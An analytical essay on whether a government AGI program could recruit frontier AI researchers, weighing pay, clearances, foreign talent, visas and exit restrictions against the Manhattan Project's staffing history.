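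Researchers often move, but mostly from one frontier lab to another. In the summer of 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she co-founded, and reportedly went back to OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

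Pay explains only part of this. According to Axios, leading researchers also want computing power, a say in what their company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Weng cited her health and a wish for a more focused job. A state AGI program with a very large computing cluster might win over researchers who feel short of computing power where they are. Giving them a say in what the program builds and freedom in their technical approach would mean trusting them with decisions that officials may want to keep.

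### Meta's hiring drive

Meta's 2025 hiring campaign is the closest thing to a test of what money alone can do. Meta had spent heavily on its Llama models but still lagged behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out to hire people who could close the gap. He invested $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and brought over its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer. In July 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported offers to researchers that could exceed $100 million for the first year alone.

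Zuckerberg worked from a list of names, meeting some candidates at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe and visiting others at theirs, sometimes with homemade soup. Meta's packages included large cash bonuses and compensation for the shares that recruits forfeited by leaving their employers, which removed the main financial reason to stay.

Meta's pay offers quickly attracted recruits. Zuckerberg's memo announcing Meta Superintelligence Labs listed eleven new hires besides Wang and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. Meta also hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, joined for a package worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. This was more than Apple paid any of its leaders except its chief executive, and Apple did not make a counteroffer.

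Some people turned down Meta's offers at first. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, refused a package with bonuses worth up to $1.5 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal, though Meta disputed the figure. He joined Meta a few months later. Sanders and Schneier mention a startup founder to whom Meta reportedly offered $250 million over four years. He eventually accepted, but press reports at the time said that he had first refused about half that much.

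Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that Meta had failed to get its top choices and "had to go quite far down their list". He had an interest in saying so, but The Wall Street Journal also reported that Meta's weak record in generative AI made some candidates hesitate. A government that has never trained a frontier model would have the same problem.

Keeping the recruits was harder. Several of the most prized left soon after arriving, some for OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta while calling Meta's offers "insane" and promising that its own shares had more room to grow. Rivals also raised pay. OpenAI let new employees' stock vest sooner and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

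A state with the same money could probably assemble a first team in a few months, as Meta did. It would then have to keep paying to hold the team together, and each offer would push up the price of the next. A state cannot count on patriotism to replace money, which seems to draw people even to the labs with the strongest sense of purpose. Altman predicted that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has reportedly worried that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission.

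### What the government pays

The General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades, sets pay for most professional federal employees. The law caps it at $197,200 for 2026. After inflation, this is close to what Oppenheimer earned, so government pay for scientists seems to have held up, but offers from other employers have risen.

Agencies can exceed the ceiling in some cases. The government can use an authority called critical pay to designate up to 800 positions that need exceptional expertise and pay them as much as a cabinet secretary, about $253,000. Paying more requires the president's written approval. Agencies can also give recruitment and retention bonuses, but another rule generally limits an employee's total pay for the year to about the same amount. All of this is far below a typical pay package at a frontier lab.

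Ethics law widens the pay gap. A federal employee generally may not work on matters that affect a company whose shares she owns, unless she gets a waiver. Nearly all work in a state AGI program would affect the frontier labs, so a recruit from OpenAI might have to sell her OpenAI shares, and she would normally lose her unvested shares when she left the company. She can defer the tax on shares she has to sell, but she would miss any later rise in their price.

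The government's main attempt to hire technologists within these limits is Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025. It offers early-career engineers two-year terms, mostly at grades 13 and 14, with expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000 (Fortune, 2025). More than two dozen companies signed up to train participants and consider hiring them afterwards. Some also agreed to nominate experienced managers who would take unpaid leave to work in government for two years. OPM wanted a first group of about 1,000.

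Tech Force hiring was slow to start. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reported in June 2026 that the program had made about 200 hires, but only around 10 had started work. By mid-November it had 500 engineers, half its goal (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026), though Kupor, OPM's director, said the program was going really well.

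His claim is defensible by the government's past standards. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year and that the US Digital Corps, a similar fellowship, had 70 in its 2024 class. Tech Force also hired faster by using Schedule A, which lets agencies skip much of the usual competitive process. But the government has been losing technical staff far faster than Tech Force can replace them. Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026) reported that nearly 20,000 federal IT workers had left under the Trump administration by June, a net loss of about 16,700.

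War Force, a Pentagon branch of Tech Force, opened in the summer of 2026 to recruit software engineers to work alongside military units. MeriTalk's *Pentagon, OPM Launch War Force Initiative to Recruit Tech Talent* reports pay of $125,776 to $197,200 for a two-year term that could be extended to four. Applicants had to be citizens who could obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance. In its launch statement, *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, OPM set a deadline of 10 July and hoped for "hundreds of highly qualified applicants". Military Times' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (2026) reports that the Pentagon later extended the deadline by a week and that the Defense Department had lost more than 27,000 technical employees by the end of 2025. OPM has not published a count of War Force hires.

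The recruiters know they can't win on salary. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*, quotes the announcement's promise of access to "policymaking and national-scale impact", which appeals to M, the value a person places on the mission. This may well work for a 26-year-old who would otherwise earn $180,000 writing business software. But these programs hire people to install and adapt AI systems in government offices and military units, so their record is weak evidence of whether the people who design frontier models would come.

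### How much the mission would have to be worth

Scott Stern, an economist now at MIT, measured how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish. He asked newly trained biologists about the job offers they had received and compared offers made to the same person. The ablest scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would distort a comparison between people. Jobs that allowed researchers to publish paid less, by roughly 20 percent in the figure that Sanders and Schneier cite.

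Stern's discount gives a rough estimate of R, the burden of secrecy and other restrictions. The estimate is shaky because it comes from biologists in the 1990s choosing between jobs with ordinary salaries. Frontier labs already keep many of their best results secret, so a researcher who moved from one to a classified program would lose less freedom to publish than a professor would. But she would also have to get a clearance and accept closer monitoring. A fifth of outside pay is a reasonable starting point for R.

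Now take a professor in 1943 who can work on either radar or the bomb, both at $4,800 a year, and a researcher in 2026 who earns $2 million at a frontier lab and has an offer at the top of the General Schedule. In both cases P is zero: the radar laboratory can also protect the professor from the draft, and nobody can draft the researcher. Counting only the pay in each outside offer, M has to be at least A + R − W − P:

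| Dollars per year | Professor, 1943 | Researcher, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: pay in the outside offer | 4,800 | 2,000,000 |
| R: burden of restrictions (assumed) | 960 | 400,000 |
| W: pay on offer | 4,800 | 197,200 |
| P: penalty for refusing | 0 | 0 |
| M needed to accept | 960 | 2,202,800 |
| M needed, as a multiple of W | 0.2 | 11.2 |

The professor has to value the mission and colleagues at Los Alamos at a fifth of his salary. Because A also includes the kind of work, and radar was useful and interesting too, he has to prefer the bomb project to radar by that much. The researcher has to value the state AGI program at eleven times her government salary, or more if she likes her present job. For someone with a $75 million package, M would have to be nearly $90 million a year.

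The result depends mostly on A. Even with no restrictions, the researcher would need an M of about $1.8 million. A taste for public service of the size that Stern measured would not close the gap either. If she gave up a fifth of her pay to serve, the state would still have to offer $1.6 million.

### Researchers who are already rich

Someone who already has $50 million may hardly notice another $2 million, so the pay gap should matter less to her than to a young engineer with a mortgage. The four technology executives who joined the Army Reserve in 2025 clearly didn't do it for the money, though they kept their civilian jobs.

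The reply is partly right, but wealth also raises the pay needed to make up for hardship. Suppose that before she became rich, the researcher would have paid $600,000 a year for the mission and $400,000 to avoid the restrictions. The job's net attraction was then $200,000, far less than the $1.8 million pay gap. If wealth makes each dollar matter a tenth as much to her, both amounts grow tenfold and the net attraction becomes $2 million, enough for her to accept. But if she had valued the mission at only $300,000, the same wealth would turn a net dislike of $100,000 into one of $1 million, and she could afford to refuse the state's job, as she could any other she found unpleasant.

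Researchers' wealth therefore makes recruitment easier for a program they like on balance and harder for one they don't. A state that hopes to recruit rich researchers would do better to improve the work than to raise the salary.

It is also unclear how many researchers feel rich enough to stop caring about pay. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of company stock still ask what would happen if their careers changed. Stock in a private company can lose its value before its holders can sell it. Some researchers also think AI will soon automate much of their work, so they want to earn as much as possible while their skills are scarce. For them, two years in government would take up some of the years in which they expect to earn the most.

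### Whether a state could match the offers

Researchers cost little compared with the machines they use. If a state hired 500 people at an assumed $5 million a year each, its annual payroll would be $2.5 billion. Sanders and Schneier put AI spending by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025, with $650 billion expected in 2026. That payroll would be about 0.4 percent of the 2026 figure. Even at $75 million each, the rate of Meta's largest offers, 500 people would cost $37.5 billion, less than 6 percent of the 2026 figure.

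The wartime proportions were similar. Five hundred scientists at $5,000 a year would have cost $7.5 million over three years, also about 0.4 percent of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion. A government willing to buy a trillion-dollar computing cluster would have no financial reason to refuse to pay the people who run it.

Paying them would be hard for legal and political reasons. A salary of $5 million is 25 times the General Schedule ceiling and more than 12 times what the president earns. The president can approve critical pay above the usual limit, but that authority was not designed for salaries on this scale, and Congress would have to fund a payroll of $2.5 billion. Members would have to defend the salaries to voters, and to generals and government scientists who earn a twentieth as much after decades of service.

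Some government salaries reach the millions. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company that sets its own pay and is funded by electricity sales, has paid its chief executive as much as about $10 million in a year. In 2020 President Trump called the salary ridiculous and demanded a replacement who would earn no more than $500,000, but the board kept its chief executive. So the law can allow such pay, and a board with its own revenue can defend it. Still, even one such salary drew a president's attack, and five hundred of them, paid from taxes, would be a much easier target.

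Private companies have trouble with this too. Apple could have afforded to match Meta's offer to Pang, but it would have had to pay him more than almost all of his superiors. Sanders and Schneier object to star salaries on broader grounds, citing studies in which larger teams produced more influential papers. They want universities to spread pay more evenly and compete on their public mission instead. Their evidence shows that teams matter, but not that a program could do without its best people. A state AGI program that loses most of its candidates to Google has failed, whereas a university can still do good science after losing a star.

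If Congress did approve $5 million a year, the researcher with a $2 million outside offer would join even if she disliked the program, as long as avoiding it was worth less than $2.6 million a year to her. But her present employer could raise her pay too. The cost of 500 researchers looks small to a government beside the $650 billion, and it looks small to the companies as well, since they are the ones spending that money. OpenAI responded to Meta within months with bonuses and faster vesting. A lab that stood to lose its core team to the state would have more reason to pay, and could do so the same week because it wouldn't need a vote.

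A government could avoid some of the political trouble by having a contractor employ the researchers, because civil-service pay limits do not apply to a contractor's staff. The government would still be bidding against companies that can afford to pay more.

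## Foreign scientists and the option of going abroad

A contractor can pay researchers more than the civil service can, but the government still decides who may see its secrets. The Manhattan Project admitted many foreigners to its staff, including citizens of countries at war with the United States. Many had lost their jobs in Europe, and the war left them few other places to work. A state AGI program would also need foreign researchers, but they could more easily work elsewhere.

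### The physicists Europe drove out

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. The economist Fabian Waldinger found that about 15 percent of the country's academic physicists lost their posts, and that their papers had attracted more than half of the citations to German physicists' work. In 1938 the dismissals spread to Austria, and Italy passed racial laws. The physicist Emilio Segrè lost his professorship in Palermo because of the Italian laws, and Fermi, whose wife was Jewish, decided to leave because of them.

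British academics set up a council in 1933 to find places for dismissed scholars. An American emergency committee offered universities part of a refugee's salary, but it could help only 335 of the roughly 6,000 scholars from all fields who asked. About 100 refugee physicists reached the United States between 1933 and 1941. They were only 2 or 3 percent of a profession of four or five thousand, but they included several people the bomb project could hardly have replaced. In late 1944 immigrants led three of the technical divisions at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe, who had lost his post in Germany, ran theoretical physics, Fermi ran a division for special problems, and George Kistiakowsky, who had left Russia after its civil war, ran explosives.

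Refugees had little bargaining power. American universities were short of money during the Depression, and some departments avoided hiring Jews. A professor with a job offer could enter outside the immigration quotas, so one who lost the offer could also lose this route into the country. Segrè was already in Berkeley when Italy dismissed him. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory there, had been paying him $300 a month. According to Segrè, Lawrence cut this to $116 when he learned that Segrè couldn't go home. In the participation inequality, Segrè's outside offer (A) had fallen sharply.

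The war ruled out most of the places where foreign scientists could still have gone. By the summer of 1940 Germany occupied Copenhagen, Paris and Leiden, three of the main centers of European physics. Britain was under attack and interning thousands of Germans and Austrians. The Soviet Union had taken in a few refugees, but its police arrested one of them, Fritz Houtermans, in 1937 and handed him to the Gestapo in 1940.

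*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, counts this concentration of experts among the conditions that AI lacks. It also says that the United States could conscript almost everyone with the relevant talents, which overstates the draft's power over senior scientists. The refugees had other reasons to join, including their fear of a German bomb. The paper is more convincing about the present, when companies pursuing profit spread AI experts among rival employers.

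### Clearance by exception

Security rules nearly kept some of these people out. Otto Frisch, an Austrian physicist in Birmingham, could not join the secret radar work at his university because he was an enemy alien, a citizen of a country at war with Britain. Uranium looked less urgent, so he was free to study it. In March 1940 he and Rudolf Peierls, a colleague born in Germany, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235. Their calculation started the British work that later changed minds in Washington. The British committee set up to examine their idea at first excluded them both because of where they came from.

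American officials were just as suspicious of foreign scientists. In a 1940 report, Army intelligence called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and advised against employing him or Szilard on secret work, but the project employed both. Fermi became an enemy alien when Italy declared war in December 1941, and for ten months he needed permission to travel between New York and Chicago while he led the effort to build the first reactor. He became an American citizen in 1944. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking for Szilard to be interned for the rest of the war. The Secretary of War refused to sign it, and Szilard kept working while Army agents followed him.

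Each of these decisions depended on officials who wanted a particular scientist badly enough to take the risk. The British Mission used the same method on a larger scale, with the British government vouching for its scientists and Groves accepting its word. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to resume sharing atomic research, and James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, brought a team of scientists to America, several of them refugees. About two dozen worked at Los Alamos, and others went to Berkeley and New York. Groves wanted the team to be British subjects, so Britain naturalized Frisch within days. Joseph Rotblat, a Pole, refused to change his nationality, and Groves let him in anyway.

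### What Klaus Fuchs cost

One of the scientists Britain vouched for was a Soviet spy. Klaus Fuchs, a German Communist, had fled to Britain in 1933. Britain interned him in 1940 and sent him to a camp in Canada, then let him return. Rudolf Peierls hired him for bomb research in 1941, and within months he was passing secrets to Soviet intelligence. He became a British subject in 1942, went to New York with the British Mission at the end of 1943 and reached Los Alamos the following August. From there he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950, and a London court sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum.

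In 1951 the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy estimated that Fuchs and other spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. Historians still argue about the figure, because Soviet physicists were capable and a uranium shortage also held them back. The case also hurt Britain, whose talks with the United States about closer atomic cooperation collapsed after Fuchs's arrest.

A rule admitting only American citizens would have excluded Fuchs, but also Frisch, Peierls, Rotblat and, for most of the project, Fermi. It would still have admitted two other Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the drafted machinist David Greenglass, both born in New York. British security officers had a German consul's report from the 1930s that Fuchs was a Communist, and they discounted it. A better investigation might have excluded Fuchs without excluding the other foreign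 physicists.

### Who does AI research in America

The United States depends more heavily on foreign talent in AI than it did in physics in 1940. The best public evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers whose papers the conference accepted in 2019. Of those working at American institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, 11 percent in India and 11 percent in Europe. The Paulson Institute, which built the original dataset, repeated the study for 2022 and found that the Chinese share at American institutions had risen to 38 percent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

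Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who works at frontier labs, which publish less and less. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one Chinese degree. That list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers may be higher. A leaked list of the researchers in Meta's superintelligence lab described half of them as coming from China.

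So far, most Chinese researchers who were already in America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in their sample who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. This is close to the earlier rate reported in CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, when nine out of ten Chinese nationals with American AI doctorates stayed for at least five years.

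A Hoover Institution study of contributors to papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, seems to show the opposite, but its sample favors people who returned to China, because anyone who stayed in America was unlikely to write a DeepSeek paper. Among contributors who had worked in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China, as did most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States. The study does show that returning researchers matter, since the 80 contributors with some American affiliation were the most cited group at the company.

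A drop in new arrivals is a bigger worry than departures, because Chinese graduates who might once have moved to California can now do frontier work at home. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, and nearly 70 percent of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China, up from 37 percent in the 2019 sample.

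The flow from other countries seems to be shrinking too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the 12-month average of net flow to the United States (arrivals minus departures) fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The report's headline describes this as an 89 percent drop since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, but net flow can also fall because more people are leaving. The dataset does not cover talent in China. On this evidence, the United States still gains slightly more researchers than it loses.

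### A citizens-only program

Under the current executive order on access to classified information, only American citizens can normally get a security clearance. An agency can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access, but only to material the US government would be willing to release to that person's country. A British researcher could therefore see quite a lot, while a researcher from China could see practically nothing.

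A citizens-only rule would exclude immigrants who have not been naturalized, but nobody publishes how many of the top immigrant researchers have been. As a rough indication, the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) says that non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates awarded in the United States.

Suppose a program has 1,000 suitable candidates at American institutions, with the same mix of first degrees as the 2019 sample. Then 310 earned their first degrees in the United States and 690 earned theirs elsewhere. If 90 percent of those with American first degrees and 30 percent of the others are citizens, the eligible pool is 279 plus 207, or 486. The citizenship rule therefore excludes 51 percent of the candidates. The last column below gives the share of eligible candidates who would have to accept to fill 300 posts.

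| Foreign-educated researchers who are now citizens | Eligible out of 1,000 | Acceptances needed for 300 posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| No citizenship rule | 1,000 | 30% |
| 60% | 693 | 43% |
| 30% | 486 | 62% |
| 0% | 279 | impossible |

In the middle case, the program has to persuade 62 percent of eligible candidates instead of 30 percent. It would need to win over people who care less about the mission or have better outside offers, and pay enough to satisfy the last person hired. Otherwise it would have to accept weaker candidates. Even these figures are optimistic, because some citizens would fail the investigation or refuse to undergo it. Having close relatives in China can delay or block an application, even from someone who has been an American for years.

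The president could soften the rule by amending the executive order, and a modern version of the British Mission could bring in researchers cleared by allied governments. Such a mission would not help with most of the 38 percent whose first degrees came from China or India. Fast naturalization would, but current law allows only five people a year to use the shortcut for extraordinary contributions to national security. A researcher on a temporary visa normally needs a green card, which can take years, and then five more years of residence. Congress would have to change the law before a program could get a Chinese engineer naturalized as quickly as Britain naturalized Frisch.

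The program could also give non-citizens unclassified work, as the national laboratories already do. But the best researchers want to work on the methods for training the best models, which the program would most want to protect.

### Visas and foreign offers

Most foreign researchers in American companies start on temporary visas, often the H-1B for skilled workers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on certain new H-1B petitions, mainly for people outside the country. Courts disagree about whether the payment is legal. A federal court in Washington upheld it that December, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and that case is on appeal. In June 2026 a Massachusetts judge ruled for 20 states that had challenged it. Mondaq's *Appeals Court Keeps $100,000 H-1B Fee Blocked* (2026) explains that the appeals court then refused to suspend the ruling, because Congress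 must clearly authorize such a charge and the laws Trump cited mention no payment.

Trump extended the measure to September 2027 anyway, and on 30 September a California judge also blocked it. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* reports that the immigration service had begun approving some petitions without the payment by late October. Employers still face some risk because the government intends to collect the money if it wins in court, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*.

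Two other changes could affect younger researchers more. The government has proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for H-1B petitions under the annual cap, including those for foreign graduates already in the country. It also tried to limit many students and exchange visitors to four years at a time, which is shorter than many doctorates. A court blocked that rule the day before it was due to take effect, and the new fee was still a proposal in mid-November, according to Pabian Law (2026).

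For a frontier lab paying a researcher $2 million a year, the $100,000 H-1B fee is 5 percent of that salary. The H-1B lottery also now favors higher salaries, so the labs may even gain. Universities and small startups have more to lose, and they train many of the people the labs later hire.

Other governments have tried to take advantage. In 2025 the European Union announced €500 million over three years to attract researchers, Britain set aside £54 million to bring in 60 to 80, and Canada promised C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000. Even the Canadian sum comes to at most C$1.7 million per person, which has to cover several years and laboratory costs. That can't compete with a frontier lab's pay, but it may appeal to a professor who has just lost a grant. In October 2025 China introduced a visa that lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer.

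Many more researchers consider leaving than actually leave. In a March 2025 survey by the journal Nature, about 75 percent of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States said they were considering it, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. The respondents came from all sciences and chose to answer, and considering a move requires no commitment. Of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang tracked, only 13 had left American institutions after six years.

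### Leaving the program, the country or both

A state AGI program has most reason to fear that its researchers will resign and take other jobs in the United States. California law makes it hard for an employer to stop staff from joining a competitor, and anyone who has signed a secrecy agreement can still take a job that does not require the secrets.

Even this kind of move is harder for foreign staff. An H-1B worker can change jobs only if the new employer files a petition, and a worker who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Depending on a visa therefore makes an outside offer worth less to the worker, much as Segrè's position in Berkeley did. But a state program could make little use of the advantage this gives employers, because under current rules it could not give security clearances to most of the people who depend on visas.

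The researcher could also leave the country. She may not have to change employer, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices abroad.

Moving an entire frontier lab abroad would be far more difficult. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could use two powers to stop such a move without asking Congress. The first is export controls on advanced chips, which apply even when a company takes its own chips abroad. The second is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block transactions with foreigners in response to an unusual threat from abroad. Blocking those transactions could freeze the company's money and stop it from transferring its models.

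A frontier lab could not leave the United States in secret, because it would need to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of employees, while smugglers move chips a few thousand at a time. If it abandoned its American assets and started again, it would still need chips from manufacturers that depend on American equipment, and a bank willing to risk its American business. Redwood thinks current officials would act, since letting a lab go would look like surrendering the country's lead. It concludes that stopping a company from leaving is easier than nationalizing it, so the labs cannot credibly threaten to move.

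This argument is strong for companies, though it rests partly on a guess about how officials would react. Redwood concedes that the same measures probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their private money, but adds that what they know is probably not enough to compete with the labs they left. Even if that is true, a researcher can turn down a state program for a foreign job she prefers, whether or not her employer there can win the race.

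The American government could make jobs abroad less attractive to AI researchers. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring American citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and a similar rule could cover AI research for named foreign employers. Anyone who has seen classified work can also be prosecuted for revealing it abroad. But the Supreme Court has treated the freedom to travel as part of a citizen's liberty since 1958. In 1981 it did let the government revoke the passport of a former intelligence officer who was exposing agents. A general ban on AI researchers leaving the country would go far beyond that.

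### China's travel limits

Some founders, researchers and executives at Chinese companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times in May 2026 (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Beijing has long restricted nuclear scientists and executives of state firms in this way, but had rarely restricted the staff of private companies. Officials reportedly chose people by their importance to the country rather than their rank.

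China's new exit rules took effect on 15 September. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that they allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security", a phrase that analysts think could cover almost anyone. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reports that, later that month, Bloomberg's sources said the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to go abroad, even for short holidays. These individual restrictions require approval but do not forbid all travel. The accounts of them rest on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people they cover.

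China has also offered researchers abroad competitive salaries, research funding and government incentives to return. Yang Zhilin returned after earning his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and later founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. His case shows how much one researcher's departure can matter when capital and colleagues are available in the destination country.

Chinese writers on science policy often cite the Manhattan Project as proof that America, too, succeeds by concentrating national resources on one goal. They compare it with China's own nuclear, missile and satellite programs. Those programs also show the value of scientists who return from abroad. Of the 23 scientists whom Beijing honored for that work in 1999, 21 had studied in other countries.

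The best known of them, Qian Xuesen, helped found American rocket research at Caltech. In 1950 American officials accused him of having been a Communist and revoked his clearance. When he tried to leave for China, they held him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. He sailed in 1955 and built up China's missile program.

Limits on leaving do help a state by stopping a rival from hiring people who know current secrets and by reducing the outside offers that an employer at home has to match. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said it is hardly surprising that China wants to prevent departures when American companies are offering tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

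Travel restrictions make recruitment harder. Walsh joked that Chinese researchers' journeys home might now be "one way journeys". Suppose a Chinese researcher in California values a job in Beijing at 100 and her present one at 90. She would return unless she valued the freedom to leave again at more than 10. Ambitious engineers still in China may also go abroad earlier, before they become important enough to restrict.

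The United States would have more to lose from such limits than China, which now trains so much of its own talent that discouraging arrivals would harm it less. If 13 percent of the same 690 foreign-educated researchers would otherwise leave over six years, as in the Chinese group in Sheehan and Zhuang's study, a perfectly effective exit ban would keep about 90 people. If the United States would otherwise attract 300 newcomers in that time (an invented figure), deterring 30 percent of them would cancel that gain.

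## An agreed enemy and a disputed threat

If a state can't match the pay at frontier labs or easily stop researchers from going elsewhere, it has to rely on M, the value researchers place on the mission and their colleagues. Fear of a German atomic bomb gave the Manhattan Project a high M from the start. AI researchers disagree about the main danger, and some think it is the government.

### Fear of Germany as a reason to join

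The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, so physicists in Britain and America had good reason to think Germany had a head start. Otto Frisch later wrote that he continued bomb research after his 1940 calculation because Britain was at war and German scientists had very probably had the same idea. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, sees a strong case in hindsight that the Allies should not have built the weapon, but he knows of no well-informed Western physicist who thought so in 1940 or 1941.

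Joseph Rotblat, the Pole whom Groves admitted without British citizenship, wrote in a 1985 essay that he overcame his scruples by deciding that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. In the passage quoted by Miller (2005) in *leaving manhatten project*, he adds that he never imagined the Allies using it, even against the Germans. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that fear of the Germans was his only reason for working on the bomb (Nuclear Museum, *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*).

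Documents from the time support these later recollections. That support matters because, after Hiroshima, fear of Hitler was the most respectable motive a bomb scientist could give. In his 1939 letter to Roosevelt, Einstein pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Frisch and Peierls argued in their 1940 memorandum that the best defense against a German bomb would be the threat of retaliation with another.

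### Scientists who declined

Isidor Rabi was strongly anti-Nazi, but he turned down Oppenheimer's offer to become associate director at Los Alamos. He stayed at the MIT radar laboratory because he thought radar was critical to the war (National Park Service, *Manhattan Project Scientists*). Lamperti quotes him as saying, "We could lose it with insufficient radar." His wife did not want to move, and he disliked bombing because it killed the innocent along with the guilty. Powers (1988), in *Rabi*, recalls that Rabi also told Oppenheimer he wanted no part in making a bomb the culmination of three centuries of physics. He still helped whenever Oppenheimer asked, and he watched the first test in July 1945.

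Rabi's choice shows why a shared enemy may not help one particular program. Fear of Germany made all war work more valuable, so it raised both M for Los Alamos and A for the radar laboratory. If it added 40 to each, a physicist had a strong reason to leave his university but no new reason to choose Los Alamos over radar. Fear of Germany favored Los Alamos only if he also believed that Germany might soon have a bomb and that his own work could make a difference. A researcher who fears China today is in much the same position, since she can reasonably think that she does more to keep America ahead at OpenAI or Anthropic than she would in a new government laboratory.

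Two other physicists refused outright. One was Lise Meitner, who had fled Berlin in 1938 because of her Jewish ancestry. A few months later, she and her nephew Frisch worked out the physics of fission. When the British asked her to join their mission to America, she replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!", according to the Nuclear Museum. Peace Magazine's *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* cites her biographer, Ruth Lewin Sime, who attributed the refusal to deep revulsion.

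Franco Rasetti, one of Fermi's closest collaborators in Rome, had moved to Laval University in Quebec. In September 1942 he turned down an offer in Montreal with ideal working conditions and a very attractive salary, according to uniFOKUS's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*. He later gave up physics to study fossils and plants.

Meitner and Rasetti had experienced fascism firsthand, yet neither fear nor money persuaded them to join the project. Both had jobs outside the United States and couldn't be drafted by it, so they had little to lose by refusing. The project found enough scientists despite such refusals, but a few famous cases can't show how common refusal was, because nobody counted the people who quietly declined.

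### Why nearly everyone stayed

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and soon began to doubt that he should be there. The size of the American effort persuaded him that Germany, fighting on several fronts, could not match it. That March, over dinner, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home.

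The security chief at Los Alamos responded with a dossier that described Rotblat as a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay, Rotblat says he easily refuted it, because the agents had recorded dates and he could show that the reported conversations were invented. The chief let him leave on condition that he told nobody why. Officially, Rotblat left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and a box containing all his papers disappeared on the way.

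Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Others may have left for the same reason, since they too might have had to give a personal excuse. Robert Wilson, who led experimental physics at Los Alamos, did not know of Rotblat's reason and believed for years that nobody had left. Wilson came from a pacifist Quaker background and had joined because he feared a German bomb. He recalled that "nobody slowed up a bit" after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and he later regretted not stopping.

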